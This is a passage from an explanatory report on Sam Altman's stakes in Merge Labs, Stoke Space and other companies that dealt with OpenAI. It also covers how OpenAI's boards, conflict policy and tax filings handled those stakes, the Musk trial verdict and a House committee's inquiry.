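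The announcement named Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". It did not mention that he was on Merge's board, whether he owned shares, or who at OpenAI had approved the investment. OpenAI had disclosed more about its purchase of Software Applications three months earlier.

### What interest remains without shares

Altman sits on Merge's board but holds no equity, according to Business Today's summary of an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report. This is a stronger claim than the Financial Times report that he would not invest, because founders often receive shares without paying for them. The court exhibit does not list Merge, which is consistent with the Journal's account but is weak evidence for it, because the exhibit gave values for 31 December 2025, two weeks before OpenAI announced the investment.

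The April report is the latest public information on the subject. Merge is a private company, so it would not have to announce giving Altman shares later, as a growing company might well do for a co-founder. OpenAI could guard against this by asking him to promise not to accept any, but no such promise is public.

If Altman has no shares in Merge and no right to any, he does not profit directly when its value rises, but his duties to the two companies still conflict. As a director of Merge, he should want OpenAI to pay a high price for Merge's shares, and as OpenAI's chief executive he should want it to pay a low one. The same conflict could arise whenever Merge needs money or the two companies negotiate over the results of their joint research.

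Altman has recognised this problem at other companies. He left Oklo's board when the company began to explore working with OpenAI, and he left Helion's in March 2026 because he could no longer hold both roles. But he was still on Merge's board in April, after OpenAI had invested in the company and agreed to do research with it. OpenAI described his role at Merge as personal, so his seat does not seem to reflect the common practice of investors putting one of their own executives on a startup's board.

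He also has non-financial reasons to want Merge to succeed. In a 2017 essay quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs*, he called a merger of humans and machines our "best-case scenario" for surviving superintelligent AI. Someone who believes that might want OpenAI to fund Merge even if it were a poor investment. His rivalry with Musk may be another motive. His only known financial interest in brain implants has been a stake in Neuralink.

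Altman's business partners may also gain from the investment. Two of Merge's other founders, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, work at Tools for Humanity, the company behind World. Blania runs the company and Altman chairs it. OpenAI has never announced a commercial agreement with World, but it has helped fund another company started by the same people. Blania's and Herbig's stakes in Merge are not public. Altman depends on Blania for World's success, and OpenAI's money may have made Blania considerably richer if his stake is large.

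Merge belongs partly to owners other than OpenAI, so spending OpenAI's money on it raises a question of conflict of interest. If OpenAI had set up its own brain-interface laboratory, Altman's enthusiasm would have raised only a question of judgement. The same is true of the many chief executives who spend company money on in-house projects they believe in. OpenAI has not explained why one of its executives started Merge outside the company. There may be good reasons, such as recruiting scientists who wanted to be founders or keeping the risks of medical devices out of OpenAI.

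Altman's lack of shares in Merge also has a disadvantage. If the company fails, he loses no money, though OpenAI and the other investors do. His confidence in Merge is therefore weaker evidence for OpenAI's directors than his confidence in Retro would be, because he put $180 million into Retro and could lose it.

Selling shares can remove a financial conflict, but it would not remove Altman's hope that Merge succeeds. The practical remedy is for him to leave Merge's board and let OpenAI's independent directors decide on any further funding. SEC disclosure rules offer little help, because a seat on the other company's board does not by itself count as a material interest in a deal. If the board seat is Altman's only formal tie to Merge, OpenAI could probably leave the investment out of the related-party section of its public S-1.

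Of the three cases, the accusation of self-dealing is weakest for Merge, since nobody has shown how Altman would make money from it. But Merge is a more serious conflict of interest than his tiny stake in Cerebras, because he helped found Merge and is still a director there.

### The approach to Stoke Space

Stoke Space, based in Kent, Washington, is developing Nova, a rocket meant to be fully reusable. Former employees of Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, founded Stoke, and Y Combinator invested in it, according to BGR's *Sam Altman Wants OpenAI To Go To Space*.

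Altman approached Stoke in the summer of 2025, and the talks picked up in the autumn, according to the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. He proposed that OpenAI buy the company or take control of it in order to put data centres in space. Fox Business' *Sam Altman eyes rocket company to take on Elon Musk* relayed the Journal's report that equity investments could have given OpenAI a controlling stake.

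The Journal revealed the talks in December 2025. GeekWire's article on that report mentioned that Stoke had gone through Y Combinator but not that Altman had a stake in it. His stake became public in April 2026, when the Journal's investigation *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line* reported that he was a shareholder through Hydrazine. Business Today's summary attributes the investment to his husband, also through Hydrazine. The difference hardly matters for a conflict of interest, because the couple would presumably share any gain, and SEC rules on related-party transactions also cover spouses.

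The size and date of the investment are unknown, so outsiders can't tell how much Altman stood to gain. His gain would also have depended on the form of the deal. If Hydrazine owned 1% of Stoke and OpenAI bought the whole company for $3 billion in cash, Hydrazine would receive $30 million. If OpenAI bought newly issued shares instead, the money would go to Stoke, and Hydrazine's gain would exist only on paper. A full purchase is therefore the most direct way for OpenAI to enrich an executive who owns part of another company, and it can bring in millions from a stake that would look trivial in a supply contract.

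Some OpenAI employees and board members were "unaware of or uncomfortable with" the Helion and Stoke proposals, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a short summary of the Journal's article. The wording combines two deals and two complaints, so it does not establish that any director was unaware of the talks with Stoke. It also does not show whether Altman had told the board about Hydrazine's stake. Altman testified a month later that he had fully disclosed his conflicts, but the published accounts of that answer do not mention Stoke.

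Early talks with a possible partner do not usually need a board's approval, and a chief executive may reasonably keep them to a small group. But he should disclose any personal stake before they start, because by the time the board votes, he may already have chosen the company and discussed the price. Altman's narrow definition of recusal would have allowed him to do both.

### Why OpenAI might want a rocket company

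Solar panels in orbit can collect sunlight almost continuously, and a data centre there would need no land or grid connection. Launches are the main obstacle, since every chip, panel and radiator has to reach orbit on a rocket. Musk owns the dominant launch company, SpaceX, and competes with OpenAI. He said of orbital data centres that "SpaceX will be doing this". OpenAI would have had an understandable reason to avoid depending on him.

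Other companies were also exploring space data centres. Google was working on a space computing project with the satellite company Planet Labs, and the startup Starcloud had launched a test satellite carrying an Nvidia chip. Altman's interest in the idea therefore does not suggest that he was looking for an excuse to help Stoke. It is less clear why he chose Stoke. Its Nova rocket had not flown when he approached the company, and although the Journal reported that he had looked into the industry more widely, there is no public account of which other rocket companies he considered.

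The timing also weakens the business case. OpenAI already had enormous commitments on Earth, and the Journal noted in April that Stoke was not close to OpenAI's core business. By then OpenAI had told employees to cut back on side projects.

The talks had ended by early December 2025. GeekWire suggested that one reason might have been Altman's instruction to staff that same week to focus on improving ChatGPT, which faced strong competition from Google's Gemini. Stoke declined to comment. There is no report that OpenAI's board or staff rejected the deal because of Altman's stake, so unlike the company's refusal to invest in Helion, the outcome is not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked.

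In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Altman called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous". The remark surprised some people involved in the negotiations with Stoke, according to Business Today. Seven months earlier, he had told the podcaster Theo Von that "maybe we put them in space".

In New Delhi, Altman was talking about present conditions and said that orbital data centres would not matter at scale this decade, which is compatible with wanting a rocket company for the 2030s. He may also have changed his mind after studying the costs, or wanted to talk down a project that Musk was promoting. But his listeners would not have known that he had recently tried to bring OpenAI into the same business through a company in which his family had a stake. The public did not learn of that stake until April.

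## How OpenAI's boards learned of and managed these interests

A board can guard against its chief executive's conflicts of interest only if it knows what he owns. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 complained that they knew too little about what he owned. Their successors strengthened OpenAI's conflict policy and put a committee in charge of it. But they have not published the policy, so outsiders must judge it from tax returns, testimony and OpenAI's own statements.

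### The rules for deals with insiders

No general rule stops a chief executive from owning part of a supplier. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware lets a corporation do business with a company in which one of its directors or officers has an interest. The interest alone does not invalidate the deal if directors without an interest, or the shareholders, approve it in good faith and knowing the material facts, or if the deal was fair to the corporation.

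The nonprofit's January 2016 bylaws, which appear in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with the state of California, contain the same test without the shareholder vote. They do not require an interested person to leave the room, so Altman could have attended a board meeting about Helion and even voted, provided that a majority of the disinterested directors knew about his stake and also voted for the deal. He stayed out of the vote, which this test did not require. But the bylaws also require directors and officers to follow any conflict policy OpenAI adopts, which may be stricter.

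When Tesla bought SolarCity in 2016, Elon Musk was the largest shareholder of both companies. A Delaware judge found in 2022 that Musk had been more involved in the deal than someone with his conflict should have been. Musk still won the case because the judge concluded that Tesla had paid a fair price.

In March 2025, Delaware rewrote its rule on deals in which an officer has a personal interest. If informed, disinterested directors approve such a deal in good faith and without gross negligence, a court can no longer block it or award damages because of the officer's interest. The directors must know about the officer's stake and any part he played in starting or negotiating the deal. Altman can therefore propose a deal between OpenAI and a company he partly owns, as he did with Helion, but this protection applies only if OpenAI's directors know that he proposed it.

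Under tax law, the price matters more. A charity's insiders face penalties if it pays them more than it gets in return. Suppose Nora's software company were a charity and she owned 40% of the battery maker instead of 30%. The battery maker would also count as an insider, because she would own more than 35% of it. If the charity paid $50 million for batteries worth $40 million, the battery maker would have to repay the extra $10 million with interest and pay a tax of $2.5 million. If it did not repay in time, it would owe another $20 million in tax. Directors who knowingly approved the deal could owe up to $20,000 between them.

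At 30%, the battery maker would not automatically count as an insider, and Helion does not either, because Altman owns only about a third of it. It is also unclear whether these penalties applied to contracts signed by OpenAI's for-profit companies. The penalties can apply to a benefit provided through a business the charity controls, but control usually means owning more than half of the business's votes, profits or capital. The nonprofit governed the for-profit companies while holding what it called a "small investment interest" in them, plus a right to any profits above a cap.

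The SEC's disclosure rule for related-party transactions above $120,000, which Oklo already has to follow, also applies to an S-1. The filing has to cover the last three financial years and explain how the company reviews such deals. If OpenAI's S-1 became public in 2026, it would go back to 2023 and include the first Helion agreement. OpenAI might be able to leave out its Reddit contract, since Altman's entities owned 8.7% of Reddit and the SEC generally disregards stakes below 10%.

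OpenAI's changing legal form determined which rules applied.

| Period | What OpenAI was | Rules on deals with insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | A nonprofit corporation | Delaware's test, tax penalties and a yearly tax return |
| 2019 to October 2025 | A nonprofit controlling for-profit partnerships and limited liability companies | The same for the nonprofit, but largely private agreements for the for-profit companies |
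| Since October 2025 | A nonprofit controlling a for-profit corporation | The same for the nonprofit, and Delaware's amended test for the for-profit corporation |
| After any stock-market listing | A public company controlled by a nonprofit | SEC disclosure and stock-exchange rules as well |

The rules were weakest during the long middle period. Delaware lets the owners of partnerships and limited liability companies narrow or drop the duty of loyalty by contract. OpenAI signed the Reddit contract and the first Helion agreement in those years, so Altman's legal duties in those deals depended partly on the wording of private agreements.

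### What OpenAI reported on its tax returns

American charities file a public yearly return, Form 990. They answer questions about their conflict-of-interest policies in Part VI and about transactions with insiders in Part IV.

In its *Form 990* returns for 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit reported that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy (line 12a), required directors and officers to disclose their interests every year (12b), and regularly monitored compliance (12c). It also reported the policy and the disclosure requirement for 2016, according to Siviq, a website that republishes tax data.

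OpenAI's explanations of how it enforced the policy are more informative than its yes-or-no answers.

| Tax year | How OpenAI enforced its policy (Part VI, line 12c) | Public access to the policy (Part VI, line 19) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Treasurer and chief operating officer sent a yearly reminder | On request |
| 2018 | Chief operating officer sent a yearly reminder | On request |
| 2021 and 2022 | Secretary sent a yearly reminder | On request |
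| 2023 | Secretary sent a yearly reminder | Only as the law requires |
| 2024 | Directors and officers completed a yearly disclosure form, and the Audit Committee oversaw the policy | Only as the law requires |

Until 2023, the only enforcement OpenAI described was an annual reminder and an offer to answer questions. OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, filed for 2018, has almost the same wording as its 2021 return. A reminder works if people volunteer everything relevant, but it doesn't assign anyone to check. The officers who sent the reminders worked for OpenAI's management, which Altman headed from 2019.

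The nonprofit reported no transactions with insiders in its 2023 and 2024 tax returns (Part IV, lines 25a to 28c), but those answers do not cover the for-profit companies' contracts. ProPublica flags conflict-of-interest transactions only in the 2016 and 2017 returns.

The 2016 transaction was a loan (line 26), and it probably helped OpenAI. Siviq's data include a donation of $3,784,637, valued as a "loan balance", and interest costs of $34,637, so someone seems to have lent OpenAI $3.75 million and then forgiven the principal and interest. The lender may have been Altman, who made OpenAI an early loan, although the Associated Press put that loan at $10 million.

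On its 2023 return, OpenAI answered no when asked whether any director or officer had a business relationship with another (Part VI, line 2). But Greg Brockman, who chaired the board until November 2023, has a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to the House Oversight Committee (2026). If he already had it in 2023, the answer may still have been correct, since the tax authority generally counts shared ownership only when each person owns more than 10% of a business or helps to run it. But he would have had a financial reason to want Altman's investments to do well while he chaired the board that supervised Altman.

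### What directors knew before the dismissal

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that the directors had complained that they knew little about Altman's personal investments or whether these posed conflicts. The lack of disclosure "made it impossible to understand" how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI, according to the report, which the House committee quoted in its letter to Altman.

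Shivon Zilis testified that the board knew about Altman's interest in Helion, probably in late 2022, which seems to contradict this. ProPublica lists the four directors who later dismissed Altman (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) as board members that year. If Zilis is right, they should have known about Helion, his largest investment, a year before they dismissed him.

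Both accounts can be true if Altman disclosed his interest in a company when it came up but never gave the board a full list. Disclosing interests case by case would have worked for Helion, because he raised the subject himself. It works less well when another executive proposes a deal, or when Altman starts talks that the board does not yet know about. Directors also need to know what he owns to notice if OpenAI repeatedly chooses suppliers in which he has a stake.

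The complaint is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's tax return. If directors and officers had to disclose their interests every year, as the return indicates, a document should have listed Altman's. Perhaps he gave the secretary a list that the directors never saw, or the policy covered only companies already doing business with OpenAI. He may also have disclosed too little. His disclosure forms from those years would settle the question, but they are not public.

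Altman's sworn answer is that he disclosed his conflicts fully. Toner has given one specific counterexample, his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund.

Other directors had dealt with conflicts by leaving the board. OpenAI said that Musk left in 2018 to avoid one, according to the car news site Teslarati. The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman gave up his seat in 2023 to avoid the appearance of conflicts with AI startups he was involved in, Fortune (2024) reported. Altman could not do the same without giving up his job as chief executive. He could have sold his stakes, but there is no public sign that OpenAI's board asked him to.

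Hoffman's departure also affected Altman's dismissal. The 2023 tax return shows that Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, all left the board between February and the end of May that year. That left six directors, including Altman and Brockman, so the other four were enough to remove Altman.

### How far his investments figured in the dismissal

In their public statement on Altman's removal, the directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and they did not mention his investments. The House committee's letter overstates the evidence when it suggests that they removed him because of those investments.

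Other known complaints about Altman were on different subjects. In an interview that Hetzner (2024) described as her first extensive remarks on the dismissal, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, citing the Startup Fund as only one example. Sutskever had helped compile a dossier of about 70 pages for the board. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the dossier accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety.

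Altman's investments probably contributed to the directors' distrust of him. They may also have mattered more than they would have if the board had trusted him, because the directors had less reason to rely on him to tell them what he owned or to mention a conflict when it became relevant. But there is no good evidence that they would have dismissed him over his investments alone.

### The WilmerHale review

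After Altman returned, OpenAI's new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review what had happened. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

WilmerHale attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust between him and the old board. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer their concerns. If his investments were one of those concerns, this criticism has some merit, because the directors could have demanded a complete list of them before deciding.

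The summary ruled out several causes for the dismissal, such as concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It did not mention Altman's outside investments, so it contains no finding for or against him on that subject. Fortune (2024) noted that it also did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

Board members Bret Taylor and Larry Summers nevertheless cited the review when they replied to criticisms that former directors Toner and McCauley published in The Economist in May 2024. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes Taylor and Summers's statement that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman. The statement does not address whether he had told the board what he owned.

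WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. This supports the directors' account that they acted because they believed Altman had not been candid with them, but it does not establish that he had misled them.

OpenAI has never published a full report of the review. The New Yorker reported that many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the directors who joined in 2024 received oral briefings, though someone involved disputed this. A written account could have helped the new board supervise Altman's conflicts by showing what he had disclosed before the dismissal and what he had left out.

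### The new policy and the Audit Committee

With the summary, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its conflict policy, creating an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and adding board committees. It did not explain how it was strengthening the policy. The Journal later reported, in a passage the House committee quoted, that the new board had set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts of directors and officers, including Altman, but had not disclosed the details.

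OpenAI's 2016 bylaws already required an audit committee. Neither OpenAI's staff nor anyone with a material financial interest in a company doing business with the nonprofit could sit on it. The committee's listed duties covered the outside auditor and the nonprofit's accounts, but not conflicts of interest.

The requirement also applied only in years when the nonprofit's gross revenue reached $2 million. By 2021 OpenAI's commercial income went to its for-profit companies, and ProPublica's figures show that the nonprofit took in just $11,728 that year and $44,485 in 2022. Unless OpenAI had changed its bylaws, the nonprofit did not need an audit committee in 2021, when Altman put $375 million into Helion, or in 2022, when he suggested Helion to the board. (It could still have chosen to have one.)

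In its 2024 return, OpenAI said that directors and officers now had to confirm each year that they complied with the policy and complete a disclosure form. It said the Audit Committee, made up solely of independent directors, oversaw the process. The process it describes is a clear improvement because the form creates a record that can later show whether someone left out an investment, and the committee does not report to Altman.

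How well this works depends on details OpenAI has not published. A yearly form can miss an investment made a month after it was filed. Altman may have to list all his holdings, or only those he thinks could cause a conflict, in which case he would still decide what the committee sees. OpenAI also has not said whether he must report a conflict before starting talks like those he held with Stoke Space.

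When Taylor vouched in 2024 for Altman's openness and compliance with OpenAI's policies, he had better information than outsiders, and as chairman he had a duty to find out whether Altman was complying. But he joined the board only in late November 2023, so he has no first-hand knowledge of what Altman told the previous directors. Even if Altman followed the policies, they may not have been strict enough.

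Taylor had a potential conflict of his own. In February 2024 he launched Sierra, a startup that makes AI chatbots for businesses and had raised $110 million. He told Fortune that he saw no inherent conflict because his job at OpenAI was "not around day-to-day operations but governance", and he promised to recuse himself whenever the two might overlap. His position is easier to defend than Altman's, since a chairman who does not run the company can stay out of a supplier negotiation more completely. But Taylor oversaw Altman while both relied on recusal to handle potential conflicts.

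As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the policy. In its tax return for 2022, OpenAI offered its governing documents, conflict policy and financial statements on request. After the dismissal, it withdrew that offer in its returns for 2023 and 2024. The law requires a charity to release its tax returns and its application for tax exemption, but not its conflict policy. The House committee has since asked for every version of the policy going back to 2015.

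OpenAI could publish its conflict-of-interest policy, including what counts as recusal, without publishing anyone's disclosure form. There are good reasons to keep the forms private, since they can reveal details about an executive's family or about startups that have not announced their investors.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. Because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and their assets, OpenAI needed them not to oppose the plan, and it agreed to conditions with each.

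The main conditions protect the nonprofit's mission from investors. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The chair of the Foundation's safety committee may not sit on the company's board, and OpenAI has to notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

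These conditions deal with the conflict between the charity and the company's investors but do little about the conflict between OpenAI and the other businesses its executives own. The main terms that the two offices announced include no limits on Altman's investments and no requirement to publish them.

The Foundation also offers only limited protection against a bad deal with one of Altman's companies, because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. If the company's directors approved an overpriced contract with Helion, most of the Foundation's directors would have to overrule their own decision. The attorneys general are more independent and can sue a charity's directors, but they would first have to learn about the contract.

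The change in legal form may matter more than the conditions. The for-profit business is now a corporation, so Delaware's amended test applies directly to its contracts, and shareholders can sue on its behalf if directors breach their duties. After the restructuring, OpenAI signed the Cerebras contract, invested in Merge Labs and made its second agreement with Helion. If anyone challenged the Helion agreement in court, it would matter whether the directors who approved it knew everything Altman had done to promote it.

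### How OpenAI compares with public companies

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit governance, says in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that a charity's board members cannot enrich themselves by taking a share of its earnings. He adds that when a charity owns a business, investors in that business do not typically get a seat on the charity's board, because that would be a conflict of interest. Ebrahim was not writing about Altman's outside holdings, and Altman takes no share of OpenAI's earnings through Helion or Stripe. But the reasoning extends fairly easily to Altman, because a director who owns a third of a possible supplier also has a financial interest that deserves similar caution.

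Public companies are usually stricter than OpenAI appears to be. Their codes of conduct commonly require executives to get permission before investing in a supplier, customer or competitor, often with an exception for small holdings in listed companies. Stock exchanges require independent directors to review related-party transactions. A listed company must also publish its code of ethics, and if its board exempts a top executive, it must normally announce the exemption within four business days.

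OpenAI has already adopted some of this, including yearly disclosure and a committee of independent directors. The largest known difference is that OpenAI is more secretive about its rules. Oklo, Reddit and Cerebras had to describe their policies on related-party transactions because they sold shares to the public, so outsiders know more about the rules at these three companies, in which Altman invested, than at the one he runs. A listing would force OpenAI to disclose much more, but it would also give its directors more legal protection. Under Delaware's 2025 amendments, courts presume that a listed company's independent directors are disinterested, and anyone who sues needs specific and substantial facts to overcome that presumption.

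Other scholars have found that American companies tolerate outside interests more than the strict principle suggests. Since 2000, Delaware has let corporations waive part of the duty of loyalty so that directors, officers or investors can take certain business opportunities for themselves. The law professors Gabriel Rauterberg and Eric Talley found in 2017 that hundreds of public companies had adopted such waivers. A company may gain more from an experienced investor's knowledge and contacts than it loses through the investor's conflicts. OpenAI's board could make this argument about Altman, who held many of his investments before he became chief executive and whose contacts have probably helped OpenAI find partners.

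This argument suits an investor who sits on several boards better than a full-time chief executive. An outside director with a conflict can miss one vote without disrupting the company, but when a chief executive has a conflict, the people who negotiate in his place still report to him and know which result would make him richer. The usual rule of asking permission before investing would not have solved OpenAI's problem either, since Altman first backed Helion, Reddit and Stripe years before he ran OpenAI. A board that hires an investor with such holdings has to decide at the start which stakes he may keep, and no such decision by OpenAI's board is public.

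## The Musk trial, Congress and the state attorneys general

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out much of what the public knows about Altman's investments. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court never decided whether Altman had put his own interests ahead of OpenAI's. During the trial, a committee of Congress and ten state attorneys general also raised his conflicts of interest. None appears to have announced findings.

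### What Musk claimed

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and filed the suit in August 2024. That November, his *First Amended Complaint* (2024) made 26 claims, including self-dealing under a California charity law. He dropped his fraud claims a few days before the trial, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). Only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained when the trial began.

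An organisation breaches a charitable trust if it accepts money for a particular charitable purpose and uses it for something else. Musk said he had given his money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but refused to dismiss the claim, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk also alleged unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. Both men denied wrongdoing, and Altman testified that only a for-profit company could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

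Neither of Musk's claims depended on Altman's stake in Helion. Musk's lawyers used Altman's outside investments as evidence, mainly about his character. The investments also helped with a weakness in Musk's case. Altman has almost no stake in OpenAI, so it was not obvious how he had enriched himself by making it a business, but he could have profited through his shares in companies that dealt with OpenAI.

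The self-dealing claim would have had the court examine the deals themselves, but Musk was in a poor position to bring it. If a charity overpays a company that its chief executive partly owns, the charity is the victim, and usually only the charity, its directors or a state attorney general can sue. Musk was no longer a director, and OpenAI (2026) pointed out in an April filing that the court had already held that he had no standing (no right to sue) on the nonprofit's behalf.

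Musk targeted the deals in his requested remedies, asking that Altman and Brockman give OpenAI's charity all their gains from its for-profit operations, "including all profits derived from self-dealing transactions", according to Law360's *Musk Wants Altman Out, Not To Boost 'Himself Personally'*. OpenAI objected that Musk was again suing on the nonprofit's behalf. Gonzalez Rogers planned to hear arguments about remedies only after the jury had considered the two main claims, so she probably would not have had to examine Altman's deals individually before then.

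The deals were also a small part of the money in dispute. Musk sought as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's charity, and the published values of Altman's holdings add up to about 2% of that.

### Musk's interest as a rival

In 2023 Musk co-founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. In February 2025 OpenAI rejected his unsolicited $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets. He said he wanted none of the damages for himself, but he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, which would have badly weakened his rival. OpenAI says Musk knew about the plan for a for-profit company, supported it and wanted sole control.

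These motives are a good reason to be careful with what Musk and his lawyers say about Altman. They matter less for the figures in the exhibit, because Altman confirmed the approximate size of his Helion stake under oath, and the value given for his Cerebras shares matches the price investors had recently paid.

### The holdings in court

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court his list of nine companies on 12 May, the day Altman first testified. Axios reported that Musk's lawyers also cited former OpenAI executives and directors who had criticized Altman's honesty. Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

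Altman's general defence was that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped out of transactions as appropriate. The day before, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, had testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*. This is stronger evidence than Taylor's earlier remarks to reporters because he gave it under oath. But Taylor joined the board only after Altman's dismissal, and Altman himself testified that he had suggested the work with Helion and taken part in the talks with Reddit.

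### Brockman's share of Altman's family office

The trial also revealed a financial tie between OpenAI's two most senior executives. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a $10 million stake in his family office, Khaleej Times reported. OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit and had no shares to offer its staff.

Altman mentioned the arrangement to Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office. Birchall emailed Musk that Altman had "compensated Greg on the side" and warned that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. Brockman testified that he and Altman had disclosed the stake in 2017 when Musk asked, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

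Altman presented such gifts as generosity towards OpenAI. He told jurors that he had contributed $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it started and then given early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Brockman's stake may account for much of this, since $10 million is almost three times $3.75 million. (The smaller sum also matches the loan that someone forgave in OpenAI's 2016 tax data, so the lender was probably Altman.)

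The stake may have helped OpenAI keep Brockman, and it also gave him a personal reason to want Altman to prosper. This was awkward in 2017, when OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it. Musk's team said the financial incentives might have compromised Brockman's independence and led him to side with Altman.

That argument is weaker today, because Brockman's OpenAI shares are worth almost $30 billion. Even if his stake in the family office had grown thirtyfold, to $300 million, it would be worth only about 1% as much. But the 2017 date means he probably held the stake throughout his time as chairman of the board that supervised Altman. The published testimony does not establish whether the other directors knew about it.

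### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had filed both of his claims too late. The charitable-trust claim had a three-year limit. OpenAI argued that the time had run out because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

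The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that a written ruling would follow.

The court did not rule on Altman's conflicts of interest. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) stresses that the jury did not decide the central claims, including whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. Gonzalez Rogers began hearing evidence on remedies while the jury deliberated. Musk's first witness, a damages expert who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, had been speaking for only an hour when a clerk interrupted with news of the verdict.

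OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one". He had a point, because the jury had to decide when Musk knew enough to sue, and it rejected Musk's account. But that finding does not clear Altman of self-dealing. Musk was also wrong to write afterwards that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity".

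The time limit that defeated Musk's suit would probably not have stopped a suit over Altman's deals. Musk sued in August 2024, so the limit affected claims about events before August 2021. Altman suggested Helion to the board in 2022, OpenAI signed its first contracts with Helion and Reddit in 2024, and it signed with Cerebras in 2025. The obstacle would have been finding someone with both the right to sue and enough information to do so.

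Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May, but it is unclear whether they have filed it. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing of Musk's claims was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's factual findings.

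In July Musk won an order that could lead to a hearing of his separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, which are about the companies' alliance, not Altman's investments. Swift and Wilts (2026) noted in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Gonzalez Rogers was sceptical of the claims.

### What the House committee asked

The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. Its Republican chairman, James Comer, asked for a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer or another executive who oversees the audit committee. He also requested all documents and communications since 2015 about that committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. He set a deadline of 22 May, but the letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to comply.

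The committee had done little investigating of its own by then. Eight of the letter's nine footnotes cite the press, and five of those cite the same April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation. The table compares the main claims with other public evidence.

| Claim in the letter | The committee's source | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The old board knew little about Altman's investments | The Journal | Toner made a similar complaint about the Startup Fund, but Zilis testified that the board knew about Helion |
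| The new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts | The Journal | OpenAI's tax return for 2024 confirms that the committee oversees the policy |
| Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion | The Journal | No public document or testimony |
| Employees avoided discussing that proposal in writing | The Journal | No public document or testimony |
| Brockman has a share of Altman's family fund | Reuters | Brockman said so under oath |

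The letter's legal theory also doesn't fully fit the facts. The House Oversight Committee wants to know whether executives divert "funds donated for charitable purposes" to raise the value of companies they partly own. But the $500 million for Helion would presumably have come from OpenAI's for-profit business, which gets its money from investors and customers rather than donors. The charity would still have borne part of any loss through its stake in that business.

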